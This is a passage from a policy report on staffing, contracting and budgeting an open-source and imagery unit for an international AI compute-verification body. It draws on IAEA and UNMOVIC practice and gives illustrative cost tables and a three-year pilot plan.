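The last safeguard is review by colleagues of other nationalities. At least two people of different nationalities should approve every finding, and at least one of them should come from neither the state concerned nor its main rival. A working unit could manage this easily, but in a seed unit the same two people check all the Chinese records, so the body would have to consider their nationalities when hiring them. If one is Chinese, for instance, the other could be Singaporean.

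## Which work should be done in-house and which contracted out?

The seed unit would have one imagery analyst instead of Andersson's minimum of three, so it would have to buy help from the first day. A unit of 20 would have more choice, but it could still pay a company to collect Chinese tenders, a university to model a cooling system or a research group to estimate how many chips a hall contains.

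### Five tests for a task

Before the unit hires a contractor, it should ask whether the job would reveal what it suspects. Suppose it wants to know more about the county's 40-megawatt hall in the invented case. If it requests everything about that county's power company, the contractor will know where it is looking. A request for every tender in the province would reveal little. If the unit can't disguise a request, its own staff should do the work.

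The body should also ask whether a job needs confidential declarations. Comparing a data hall with the state's register does, so that work cannot be contracted out. States would be much less willing to declare where their chips are if the body passed the list to a consultancy.

The unit also needs to be able to tell good work from bad. A fluent reader can check a translated tender in minutes, but if a contractor reports that a data hall can hold 20,000 chips, a unit without an engineer has to take the figure on trust. Professional reputation may not help much. After an IAEA symposium in 2018, Open Nuclear Network, a group that studies nuclear risks using open sources, described imagery analysis outside governments and militaries as still "at a nascent stage". For each important job it contracts out, the unit should therefore employ at least one person who could do the work, even if more slowly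 than the contractor.

Steady demand favours staff. If a contractor costs twice as much per week as an employee who works 44 weeks a year, employing someone becomes cheaper once the unit needs more than 22 weeks of that work. (These figures are only an illustration.)

The number of suppliers matters because a sole supplier can raise its price or stop offering the service. With several suppliers, the unit can also compare their answers.

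Either the secrecy test or the declarations test can rule out a contractor on its own. The other three tests are matters of degree, and the unit can often do better on them, for example by hiring an engineer who can check the estimates it buys.

### What the IAEA gets from outside

The IAEA has never done all its information work itself. Much of the outside help comes through Member State Support Programmes, which began in 1977 and now number 24, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. The agency needed this help partly because it had no dedicated budget for research and development, as its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) explains. Jacques Baute, then director of SGIM, wrote in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018) that much of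 the agency's progress in these fields would not have happened without the programmes.

The IAEA's *D&IS Programme 2012–2013* says that the regular budget paid for most routine collection and analysis of open sources. Governments mainly helped with new tools, additional sources and specialist skills.

To get this help, the IAEA proposes a task and a government decides whether to accept it, which can take time. In the year to March 2011, the UK Support Programme considered 19 proposals and accepted six, and 12 were still pending at the end of that year. An AI unit could not rely on this process for work it needed within a month.

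Britain has paid for two Regional Information Collection Centres, one for East Asia and one for the Middle East, for more than a decade. They send the IAEA monthly abstracts of scientific and technical papers in the original languages, country profiles, political updates and reports on request, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, which covers 2021 to 2024. The IAEA's own staff in Vienna compare this material with declarations and inspection results, a comparison that Barletta and colleagues say the agency is uniquely placed to make.

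The centres add to the agency's own research but could not replace it. *UK Safeguards Support Programme* (Holmes and Tushingham, 2017) lists one year's open-source output from the British programme as seven updated state profiles, three special reports and eight reports on who manufactures particular sensitive technologies. The IAEA was already compiling more than 100 state files a year in 2009. The National Nuclear Laboratory states that the agency would have less confidence in its conclusions without the centres' information, but it manages the British programme, so it is not a neutral judge.

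A government that pays for a regional centre can also influence which documents reach the inspectorate, even if every document is genuine. The IAEA reduces this risk by taking material from several countries. In 2012 its suppliers of open-source information included Belgium, France, Russia, South Africa and South Korea as well as Britain. An AI body that got all its Chinese documents from a centre funded by the US government would lack this protection.

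The European Commission's Joint Research Centre agreed to give SGIM a program called Rapid News Service, which works with the Commission's media-monitoring system to gather articles and build newsletters. The Commission supplied it through its own support programme, and SGIM was testing it around 2012 to save time on its daily highlights. Analysts in Vienna remained responsible for the newsletter.

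King's College London developed methods for analysing trade data for the British programme. Its researchers also built tools for open-source analysis with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation. SGIM got some of its trade expertise from within the IAEA. Baute explains that after Libya's secret nuclear programme came to light in 2003, the agency transferred a team that had been reviewing Iraq's import contracts. An AI body might likewise find a chip-trade specialist in its own licensing or declarations office before looking for a contractor.

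The IAEA buys satellite images from companies and interprets them itself. Britain initially supplied the new imagery unit with an analyst who knew nuclear sites, and from 2003 helped pay for images and equipment. Governments were also expected to fund improvements. The plan for 2012–2013 lists no imagery development work supported by the regular budget.

Inspectors wipe surfaces at nuclear sites with cloths that pick up microscopic particles, and the IAEA sends some of these samples to a network of outside laboratories. Britain pays for one of them, AWE Aldermaston, which also works on British nuclear weapons. The IAEA needs to be impartial, but it can use a laboratory with such ties because it does not have to trust any single laboratory. It has laboratories of its own, compares results between laboratories, and evaluates the data in Vienna.

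It also tests the laboratories by sending them cloths on which its staff have put particles of known composition, then checking whether they find the particles and measure them correctly. This is the part of the system most worth copying. An AI unit could ask a contractor to collect tenders from a county the unit has already searched thoroughly, and count how many the contractor finds.

The network has also lost a supplier. In November 2010 the British company QinetiQ announced that it was closing its analytical facilities for commercial reasons. Its method of analysing particles was faster than Aldermaston's but less accurate. The British programme helped Aldermaston take over QinetiQ's method, so the service continued, but Britain then had only one laboratory for these samples instead of two.

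Outside laboratories have not ended the queues either. Around 2012 the IAEA's laboratory network was at maximum capacity, and shortages in some areas were causing substantial delays. The IAEA still lists the network's capacity and quality among its top priorities for outside support in 2026.

### What UNMOVIC bought

UNMOVIC had no inspectors in Iraq for almost three years after the Security Council created it in December 1999, so it had to get information elsewhere. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, UNMOVIC arranged for one American and one French company to monitor the media. The American company identified about 100,000 reports on Iraq or weapons of mass destruction and found less than 1% of them relevant. Sorting through the other 99,000 would have been a poor use of weapons experts' time, which is a good reason to contract out media monitoring.

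UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) mentions several other purchases. The commission had a contract for commercial satellite images. It had received an independent study of open-source information on Iraq's weapons capabilities since the previous inspectors left, and it was looking for further reviews, especially of non-English material. It also hired short-term consultants for skills it did not need continuously, such as archive design.

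UNMOVIC kept the interpretation of images in-house. Its experts compared new images with some 15,000 older ones, looking mainly for construction and other changes at sites inspectors had once monitored. After the 2003 invasion, when inspectors had again left Iraq, the commission used images from the American company DigitalGlobe to check these sites. UNMOVIC's *Imagery, remote-sensing and geographic information systems* (2004) reports that equipment was missing from some of them and whole buildings had been dismantled. A contractor could have noticed the missing buildings, but UNMOVIC's staff had the records of what the buildings had contained.

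Some governments were suspicious of private suppliers. *Private Firms Aid UN on Sanctions* (Lynch, 2001) reports that a Security Council committee paid the American security company Kroll nearly $100,000 to trace an Angolan rebel leader's assets. French diplomats worried that Kroll might help American intelligence agencies, and Russia and some developing countries thought such contracts could infringe on states' sovereignty.

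But governments did not necessarily prefer UN staff. Lynch also describes Secretary-General Kofi Annan's proposal for an in-house analysis unit that would combine the UN's databases and its officials' reports. Some governments stalled the proposal because they saw it as an attempt to create a central intelligence agency. An AI verification body should expect objections whether it does the work in-house or contracts it out, so it should choose on practical grounds and publish its reasons.

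### The North Korea study

Outside researchers can do much more than collect documents if they have enough time. From 2019 to March 2026, VERTIC, a London-based organisation that specialises in treaty verification, led a Canadian government-funded study of North Korea's nuclear programme. Its partners included the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Royal United Services Institute and Open Nuclear Network, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* (2026).

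In the first phase, VERTIC and the James Martin Center modelled North Korea's production of nuclear material, from mining uranium to making material for weapons. Open Nuclear Network used the results to examine what kinds of nuclear force the country could build, since material used in one type of weapon is not available for another. In the second phase, the researchers extended their forecasts to 2034 and studied parts of the programme in more detail.

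One of these studies shows the value of a specialist partner. VERTIC and Open Nuclear Network could monitor a reactor at Yongbyon in satellite images, but the images did not show how much plutonium it might produce. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden helped model the reactor's core. Together, they worked out plausible ways of running the reactor and what an observer might see in each case. An AI unit could use a similar partnership to study how a data hall's cooling equipment behaves during a long training run.

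For another study, Open Nuclear Network compared North Korea's high-explosive test sites with known or suspected ones in other nuclear-armed states. It first published a guide to what such tests look like, because it thought researchers had neglected the subject. Such background work is useful to an inspectorate for years, but the inspectorate's own analysts would struggle to find time for it between requests about particular sites.

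The researchers could also discuss their work openly. They invited other specialists to criticise it at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. In March 2026 they presented the findings in Vienna to an audience that included diplomats from Russia, South Korea and France (Open Nuclear Network, *VERTIC and ONN Present Multi-Year Project Findings on the DPRK’s Nuclear Programme*, 2026).

No inspectors can currently check the estimates inside North Korea, so the study is better evidence of what outsiders can produce than of how accurate their estimates are. It also took almost seven years, so an AI body should commission studies like this on general questions, such as how a state might hide a large cluster, rather than on a particular data hall that may open in June.

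### The case for each side

Outside groups can often start work before an international body could recruit its own staff. Some already have data and tools the unit would need, such as Epoch AI's database of data centres and its model for estimating cooling capacity. They can also employ people who would not join the body because of its pay or term limits.

Independent groups' freedom to publish protects against political pressure. If a Director-General withheld a finding about a hall in the United States or China, an independent group could publish its own report on it. The body should therefore want such groups to exist even when it has no contract with them.

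The same groups may depend on one or two donors. If Canada had ended its funding for the North Korea study in 2022, the forecasts and the later technical studies might never have appeared. A group may also have clients with an interest in its findings. For example, a group that estimates computing capacity could also sell advice to an AI company whose data centres the unit examines, or to a government that wants to show that a rival is cheating.

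Outsiders also waste effort because they cannot see states' declarations. Suppose a group finds 50 large halls in a country and the state has declared 47 of them. The unit's staff could set aside the 47 in an afternoon and concentrate on the other three, while outsiders would have to investigate all 50 or guess which ones were undeclared.

In-house work also has drawbacks. Hiring is slow, secrecy rules limit whom staff can consult, and a small team can repeat the same mistake for years because everyone learned the method from the same colleague. The IAEA's 2012–2013 plan says visits by outside consultants gave its analysts a chance to improve their methods and technical knowledge. Staff are also more exposed than contractors to pressure from member states.

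On balance, the unit should make its judgements in-house and buy much of its material and some of its technical help. The deciding factor is that an outsider could not get the full picture without seeing information in states' declarations that the body has promised to protect.

### Six tasks

The table applies the tests to six of the unit's main tasks. The entries are judgements, and the number of suppliers in particular could change quickly.

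| Task | Reveals suspicions? | Needs declarations? | Can the unit judge quality? | Demand | Suppliers | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News monitoring | Little, if topics are broad | No | Yes, from samples | Steady | Many | Contractor filters, staff select |
| Chinese document collection | Only if targeted | No | Yes, with Chinese-speaking staff | Steady | Some | Contractor for bulk, staff for specific leads |
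| Image purchase | Yes, through the locations | No | Yes | Steady | Several | Companies supply, staff order |
| First-pass image reading | Yes, at suspect sites | No | Yes, by rereading some images | Uneven | Some | Contractor for known sites, staff for suspect ones |
| Compute estimates | Yes, at suspect sites | For comparison | Only with an engineer | Uneven | Few | Staff, with outside checks on methods |
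| Final assessments | Yes | Yes | Outsiders lack the full evidence | Steady | None | Staff only |

Collecting Chinese documents is the task that most needs to be split between staff and contractors. A contractor outside China could download the procurement websites of a hundred counties every week without learning which county interests the unit. Staff would search that collection on the closed network and make any further searches themselves.

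First-pass image reading means checking whether anything in a new image has changed enough to need an expert. It could help the seed unit a great deal, because the unit's one imagery analyst can complete 36 tasks a year, which would otherwise cover only nine sites.

Suppose instead that a contractor reviews images of 25 known sites, also four times a year, and refers 20 of the 100 reviews to the analyst. The analyst studies those 20 and rereads a random eight of the other 80 to check the contractor's work. If each takes as long as an ordinary task, the analyst has 28 tasks and enough time left for searches equal to eight more. The unit would cover almost three times as many sites. The saving would shrink if there were more construction and the contractor had to refer half the reviews.

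The contractor must know what to look for. *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, describes a 2018 trial in which Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky monitored an industrial plant under construction. Fewer than 50 images showed thousands of changes, only a fraction of which were analysed. The paper stresses that analysts looking for nuclear activity need to understand the nuclear fuel cycle, or they may mistake ordinary industrial work for something suspicious. A contractor for an AI unit would similarly need to know which changes at a data centre matter, such as a new row of cooling units, and which do not, such as a fuller car park.

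Compute estimates are the hardest work to assign. Epoch AI has more experience with them than a new inspectorate would, and a unit that ignored that experience would probably make avoidable mistakes. But asking Epoch AI about an unfamiliar building would reveal the unit's interest in it. The unit could instead pay for a licence to the cooling model, run it on the closed network, and ask the model's developers to test the unit's engineers on declared sites. This would improve the staff's work without revealing any suspect hall to the developers.

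### Terms that reduce the risks

**Decoy requests.** If the unit orders images of a suspect hall along with four decoy sites, a supplier that knows about the practice has only a one-in-five chance of guessing the real target. But if the unit orders the hall again a month later with four new decoys, the supplier can identify it as the only place on both lists. The unit therefore has to use the same decoys for as long as the case lasts.

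The decoys must also look plausible. A suspect hall would stand out in a list of famous data centres, so some decoys should be ordinary warehouses or half-built industrial parks. Buying five images instead of one is expensive, but the unit can reduce the waste by choosing decoys it would want to examine anyway in its searches for undeclared sites.

**Suppliers in different countries.** Hans Blix told Lynch in 2001 that UNMOVIC did not want to "depend on any one supplier of information or of technology". A March 2026 report by the journalist Ken Klippenstein suggests why this still matters. He reported that the US Space Force had sent written guidance to "virtually all" commercial satellite companies during the war with Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms* (2026). A source told him that companies were willing to comply because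 almost all of them got most of their revenue from government contracts. This is one person's account. A company could harm an inspection just by delivering an image late, even if it did not falsify the image.

The unit should use suppliers that answer to different governments, and should order directly from at least two of these suppliers. In the Sandia trial, BlackSky placed orders with seven other satellite companies and received 26 of the 33 images it requested, on average within two days of capture. So one broker can provide access to many satellites, but it also sees every order. Haddal and colleagues also found that images from different companies varied in angle, light and sharpness, which made them harder to compare. The unit might therefore use one main supplier for each region and a second for spot checks.

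Having two collectors search for the same documents also lets the unit use the overlap between their results to estimate how many both have missed. Suppose one contractor finds 80 relevant tenders in a province and another finds 60, with 48 in common. The second contractor has found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it has found 60% of all relevant tenders, its 60 imply a total of about 100. Together the two contractors have found 92, so about eight are probably missing.

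This estimate assumes that the contractors search independently. If the same government website blocks both, or both use the same keywords, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of missing tenders will be too low. The unit should therefore give them different search methods and, where possible, hire them in countries with different access to Chinese websites.

Contractors should name all their funders and major clients from the past three years, and report any new ones within a month. The unit should match restrictions on contractors' other clients to the job, because a complete ban on clients in government or the AI industry could leave it with hardly any satellite companies. A company that sells images to the Pentagon can still sell them to the unit, but a consultancy paid by an AI developer should not estimate the capacity of that developer's data centres or of its rivals'.

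The same rule should apply to free work. The IAEA is exploring a fund through which private companies could contribute money, services or equipment to safeguards innovation. An AI verification body should not accept such gifts from the companies it inspects, even for something as harmless as translation software.

**Rights to data and methods.** The unit needs the original documents and images as well as the contractor's conclusions. It also needs to be able to show them to others, because the model charter promises the evidence to the state concerned and later to all parties. A standard image licence may not allow that, so the body should negotiate this right before it buys. A possible clause would read:

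> The supplier shall deliver all source files, search terms, code and assumptions behind its work. The body may keep and reuse them after the contract ends, and may share them with any party to the agreement. The supplier shall not disclose what the body asked for.

Some research groups will refuse these terms because they depend on publishing. For general studies, the unit could let them publish everything, including findings it dislikes, and restrict only work connected with a particular case. The unit would lose their help on sensitive questions but keep them as independent critics.

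The contract should also require the supplier to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to train its successor. A bankrupt supplier may be unable to do either, so the unit should receive the files every month, and its own staff should use them once a year to repeat a small part of the work.

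## What would the unit cost?

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) contains the closest thing to a published price for this work. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million (39%) goes to nuclear verification. Within that, the Information Analysis subprogramme gets €14.4 million, divided among four projects.

| Project | Regular budget, € million | Unfunded, € million |
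|---|---|---|
| States' declarations | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Measurements and samples | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Satellite imagery and related analysis | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Open sources and commercial databases | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 14.4 | 5.2 |

"Unfunded" work is planned work that the IAEA can do only with voluntary contributions. The last two projects are the closest match to an AI unit. Together they have €7.5 million from the regular budget, and the IAEA would like another €3.3 million. These figures are in 2026 prices, which equal 2025 prices because member states refused a 3.8% increase for inflation. The preliminary figures for 2027 are almost the same.

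The IAEA does not publish how much of the €7.5 million it spends on analysts, images or databases, or how many people it employs on the two projects. The €7.5 million also excludes most computing, since a separate subprogramme for safeguards computer systems and security gets €18.2 million. Offices, lawyers and personnel staff come under other budget headings. The full cost of the IAEA's open-source and imagery work is therefore well above €7.5 million.

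The IAEA acquired 1,768 images in 2023. If it had spent the imagery project's whole regular budget on them, it would have paid about €1,700 for each. That is a rough ceiling, because the same budget also has to pay analysts. Unless donors covered much of the bill, the average price must have been far below the $3,700 that Andersson expected in 2000.

### Two illustrative budgets

The table gives illustrative annual costs, in thousands of US dollars, for the seed unit of six people and the working unit of 20. Published figures support the starting pay, the price of AI chips and the upper rate for overheads. Everything marked "assumed" needs a supplier's quotation before anyone relies on it.

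| Line | Seed unit | Working unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,110–1,430 | 3,220–4,140 | IAEA starting pay, plus 40% to 80% for pensions, insurance and allowances (assumed) |
| Satellite images | 75–450 | 250–1,500 | 150 and 500 images a year at $500 to $3,000 each (assumed) |
| Databases | 50–150 | 150–500 | Company, trade and patent data (assumed) |
| Chinese sources | 50–150 | 100–400 | Bulk collection from outside China, and paid data (assumed) |
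| Computing and AI models | 80–200 | 150–500 | Published chip price; quantity and running costs assumed |
| Secure systems | 150–500 | 300–1,000 | Closed network, one-way link and guarded rooms (assumed) |
| Translation | 20–80 | 50–250 | Languages the staff cannot read (assumed) |
| Outside contracts | 200–600 | 300–1,000 | Image reading, studies and short-term experts (assumed) |
| Travel and training | 30–90 | 100–300 | $5,000 to $15,000 a person (assumed) |
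| Overheads | 265–1,020 | 690–2,690 | 15% (assumed) to 28% of the lines above |
| Total | 2,030–4,670 | 5,310–12,280 | |

The staff line assumes that the seed unit has a head at P5 and five people at P4, and that the working unit has two people at P5, seven at P4, seven at P3 and four at P2. The body's finance office should replace the 40% to 80% range with the UN system's standard costs for posts at each grade. The line does not cover health insurance for retired staff. At the end of 2023 the IAEA owed €409 million for this and had set nothing aside.

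The working unit's 500 images include 240 for reviewing 60 sites four times a year. The rest are for searches, decoys and spot checks on suppliers. The upper price of $3,000 is higher than the price implied by the IAEA's budget, because an AI body would need a licence to show its images to every party to the agreement.

The computing estimate is based on the university purchase that Reuters found, of two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000). At that rate, a server with eight chips would cost about $520,000, or $130,000 a year over four years. The university was under American export restrictions, so a lawful buyer would probably pay less.

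The upper rate for overheads is the IAEA's own. Its management and administration cost €94.6 million, which is 28% of what it spends on all its other programmes. A unit inside an existing organisation might need only 15%, but a new body has to set up its own payroll, legal office and council meetings.

In the working unit, the two technical lines, computing and secure systems, together cost between 11% and 19% as much as the other lines before overheads. The IAEA's safeguards computer systems cost 14% as much as the rest of its safeguards implementation, which is within that range.

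The budget lines are unlikely to all come out low or all come out high. The midpoints are $3.4 million for the seed unit and $8.8 million for the working unit. The seed unit costs more per person, about $560,000 compared with $440,000, because its staff are more senior and even six people need a closed network.

### What drives the total

The working unit costs $7.1 million before overheads, using the midpoint of every budget line. Staff account for 52% of that and images for 12%. However, images account for a quarter of the gap between the low and high figures, while staff account for less than a fifth. The body should therefore get firm quotes for images before it debates salaries.

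Andersson's blueprint had the opposite balance, with images costing about twice as much as processing and analysis. The fair comparison is with the working unit's imagery team alone, where seven analysts at the average midpoint cost of $184,000 come to $1.3 million and their images to $0.9 million. In the blueprint, an image cost about 3.4% as much as a year of an analyst's work, compared with about 1% here. The reversal depends on the assumed price of an image. At $2,600 each, the images would cost as much as the analysts.

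The next table tests the $7.1 million against changes in the number of sites, the price of images and the pay of AI specialists.

| Change | Effect before overheads |
|---|---|
| 120 sites instead of 60 | +$1.7 million (24%) |
| 120 sites, but each analyst does twice as many reviews | +$0.4 million (6%) |
| Images at half the price | −$0.4 million (6%) |
| Five AI specialists at $500,000 each | +$1.6 million (22%) |
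| Five AI specialists at $3 million each | +$14.1 million (198%) |

Doubling the number of sites would mean 480 reviews a year, which would require seven more analysts at Andersson's rate. Their pay would be three-quarters of the extra cost. If better software doubled the rate, the original seven could do all the reviews, and the unit would only need to buy more images. Software that saves analysts' time is therefore worth more to the unit than a good discount from a satellite company.

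Paying market salaries is the one change that could put the unit far over budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a pay range for senior machine-learning engineers. At the top of that range, five engineers would cost more than twice as much as everything else in the unit. Even at the bottom, they would cost the same as 13 or 14 ordinary posts. Hiring ten such engineers for two weeks each would cost about $200,000 at the lower rate, which the budget for outside contracts would cover.

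### When members pay late

Members of an international body may approve its budget but not pay their share on time. In 2023, IAEA members owed the agency more than €200 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Director General Rafael Grossi told the board that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. Payments recovered in 2024, but in June 2026 the agency again had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

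The United States and China are together responsible for about 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the agency has to reschedule or, in some cases, drop planned work as a result. The only penalty is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay many months late without penalty.

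The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is in a similar position. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid what it owed, and it might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

A shortfall of that size would hurt an open-source unit disproportionately. The body cannot easily dismiss staff in the middle of a contract, so the cuts would fall on everything else. If the working unit lost a quarter of its $7.1 million budget, it would have to cut its spending on images, data, computing and contracts by about half, leaving its analysts with much less to analyse.

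Inflation could also gradually erode the unit's budget. The IAEA's members approved the same amount for 2026 as for 2025, and in May the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, noted that the draft for 2027 again left out the 3.8% price increase. If an AI unit's budget stayed flat for five years while its costs rose at that rate, it would lose 17% of its buying power, equivalent to more than three of its 20 posts.

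Such budgets have little slack to absorb late payments. The IAEA spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. An AI body therefore needs a reserve, which will be easiest to get at the start, when the founders still want the agreement to succeed. Suppose the United States and China owe 45% of the contributions and pay nothing until the year is over, while everyone else pays on 1 January. If the body spends evenly, its money runs out in mid-July. A reserve of six months' costs, $4.4 million for the working unit, would cover the rest of the year. If the agreement begins with only those two members, each will presumably pay about half, and that reserve would cover one of them paying a year late, but not both.

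### Who should pay for what

The IAEA wrote in January 2026 that its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements increasingly depend on voluntary support. Its 2026 budget is divided the same way. The regular budget covers 98% of the planned cost of the three subprogrammes for inspecting and evaluating states, but only 70% of the planned cost of the open-source and imagery projects. The other 30% is for developing methods and for support tasks.

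This division would work badly for a new AI unit because almost everything the unit does in its first years, from labelling examples to building the closed network, would count as development. If a finance committee copied the IAEA's rule, the unit could end up dependent on donors before it had made any findings.

Voluntary money can also skew what the unit collects. If the United States offered $1.5 million a year to collect Chinese records, and nobody offered a similar sum for American records, the unit would learn far more about China than about the United States. That $1.5 million is six times the midpoint for Chinese sources in the table. Pearls and Irritations warns that such funding can give donors disproportionate influence over the IAEA's priorities. It traces the practice to governments that held down the regular budget while paying extra for the programmes they cared about.

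The unit should still accept some donations, since Jacques Baute credited national support programmes with much of the IAEA's own progress in this field, but it should limit what they pay for. Compulsory contributions should pay for the head, the editor, the analysts who cover the United States and China, routine images and the closed network. Donors could pay for training, software tests, general studies and the few government-funded experts the unit accepts, but they should not be able to choose which country or company their money is spent on.

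Capping voluntary money at 20% of the unit's budget, and any one donor's share at 5%, would also help. The largest gift to the working unit would then be about $440,000 a year, and the unit could lose it without having to close a line of work. The IAEA is trying to make the donations it receives more predictable by asking governments to commit to particular areas, such as training or laboratories, for longer periods. An AI body could similarly ask for three-year pledges.

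These rules deal with the smaller of the two risks, because a donor limited to 5% has much less leverage than a member that owes 45% and can decide when to pay. Pearls and Irritations calls the late payments to the IAEA "bullying behaviour", although a late payment may also have domestic causes. Whatever the cause, the reserve probably protects the unit's independence more than any rule about gifts.

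### A three-year spending plan

The plan below starts with pilots, as Andersson's did, but adds a yearly decision on whether to stop. Its amounts are illustrative and use the midpoints above.

| Year | Work | Cost | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilots with three staff on one-year contracts | $1.6 million | Create the seed unit, or stop |
| 2 | Seed unit of six, with access to declarations | $4.4 million | Grow, stay at six, or stop |
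| 3 | Growth from six to 20 people | $6.1 million | Keep 20, shrink, or stop |

In year 1, the unit would run pilots, which could begin before the agreement takes effect because they need no secret information. One would measure how many sites an analyst can review in a year. Another would try the overlap test on two contractors collecting tenders from the same Chinese province. The year's budget would pay for about 100 images, for consultants, and for inspectors to try out the results.

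The most important pilot is a search with known answers. The organisers would choose 30 data halls that appear in permits or that cooperative owners have disclosed, keep the list from the analysts, and see how many they find. If the analysts found 15, the true detection rate for similar halls would probably be between a third and two-thirds. That range is imprecise, but it would be better evidence than the 60% assumed earlier to illustrate the value of a clean search result. The body could decide in advance to stop if the analysts found fewer than a set minimum, perhaps ten of the 30, which would limit the loss to about $1.6 million.

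**Year 2.** The seed unit would cost about $3.4 million to run, plus $1 million in advance for the closed network's equipment. It could now compare its leads with the state register. At the end of the year, the body should check the unit's records to see whether any lead prompted inspectors to ask a question or make a visit they would otherwise have missed, and count the hours the unit spent on leads that came to nothing.

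The hidden test items in the unit's incoming material are a fairer measure of its performance than the number of violations it finds, because a unit can do its job and still find no secret data centres if the country has none. The unit can also repeat these tests every year, whether or not anyone is cheating.

The body should not hire another 14 people unless compulsory contributions cover the core posts and the reserve is full. If either condition is not met, the unit can stay at six people for another year and keep covering only the United States and China. That would frustrate other members, but hiring analysts on a donor's promise would be worse.

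If new staff arrive evenly through year 3, the unit will average 13 people and cost about $6.1 million that year, bringing the three-year total to about $12 million before any reserve. The body should hire language analysts and engineers early but fill the seven imagery posts in stages, because four may be enough once the review rate has been measured. From the fourth year, the full unit would cost about $8.8 million a year.

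The Executive Council would presumably take these decisions, and the United States or China might want to close a unit that had embarrassed it and cite cost as the reason. The body should therefore set the tests before each year begins and have the outside panel publish the results. The council could still vote to close the unit, but every member would know whether it had passed.
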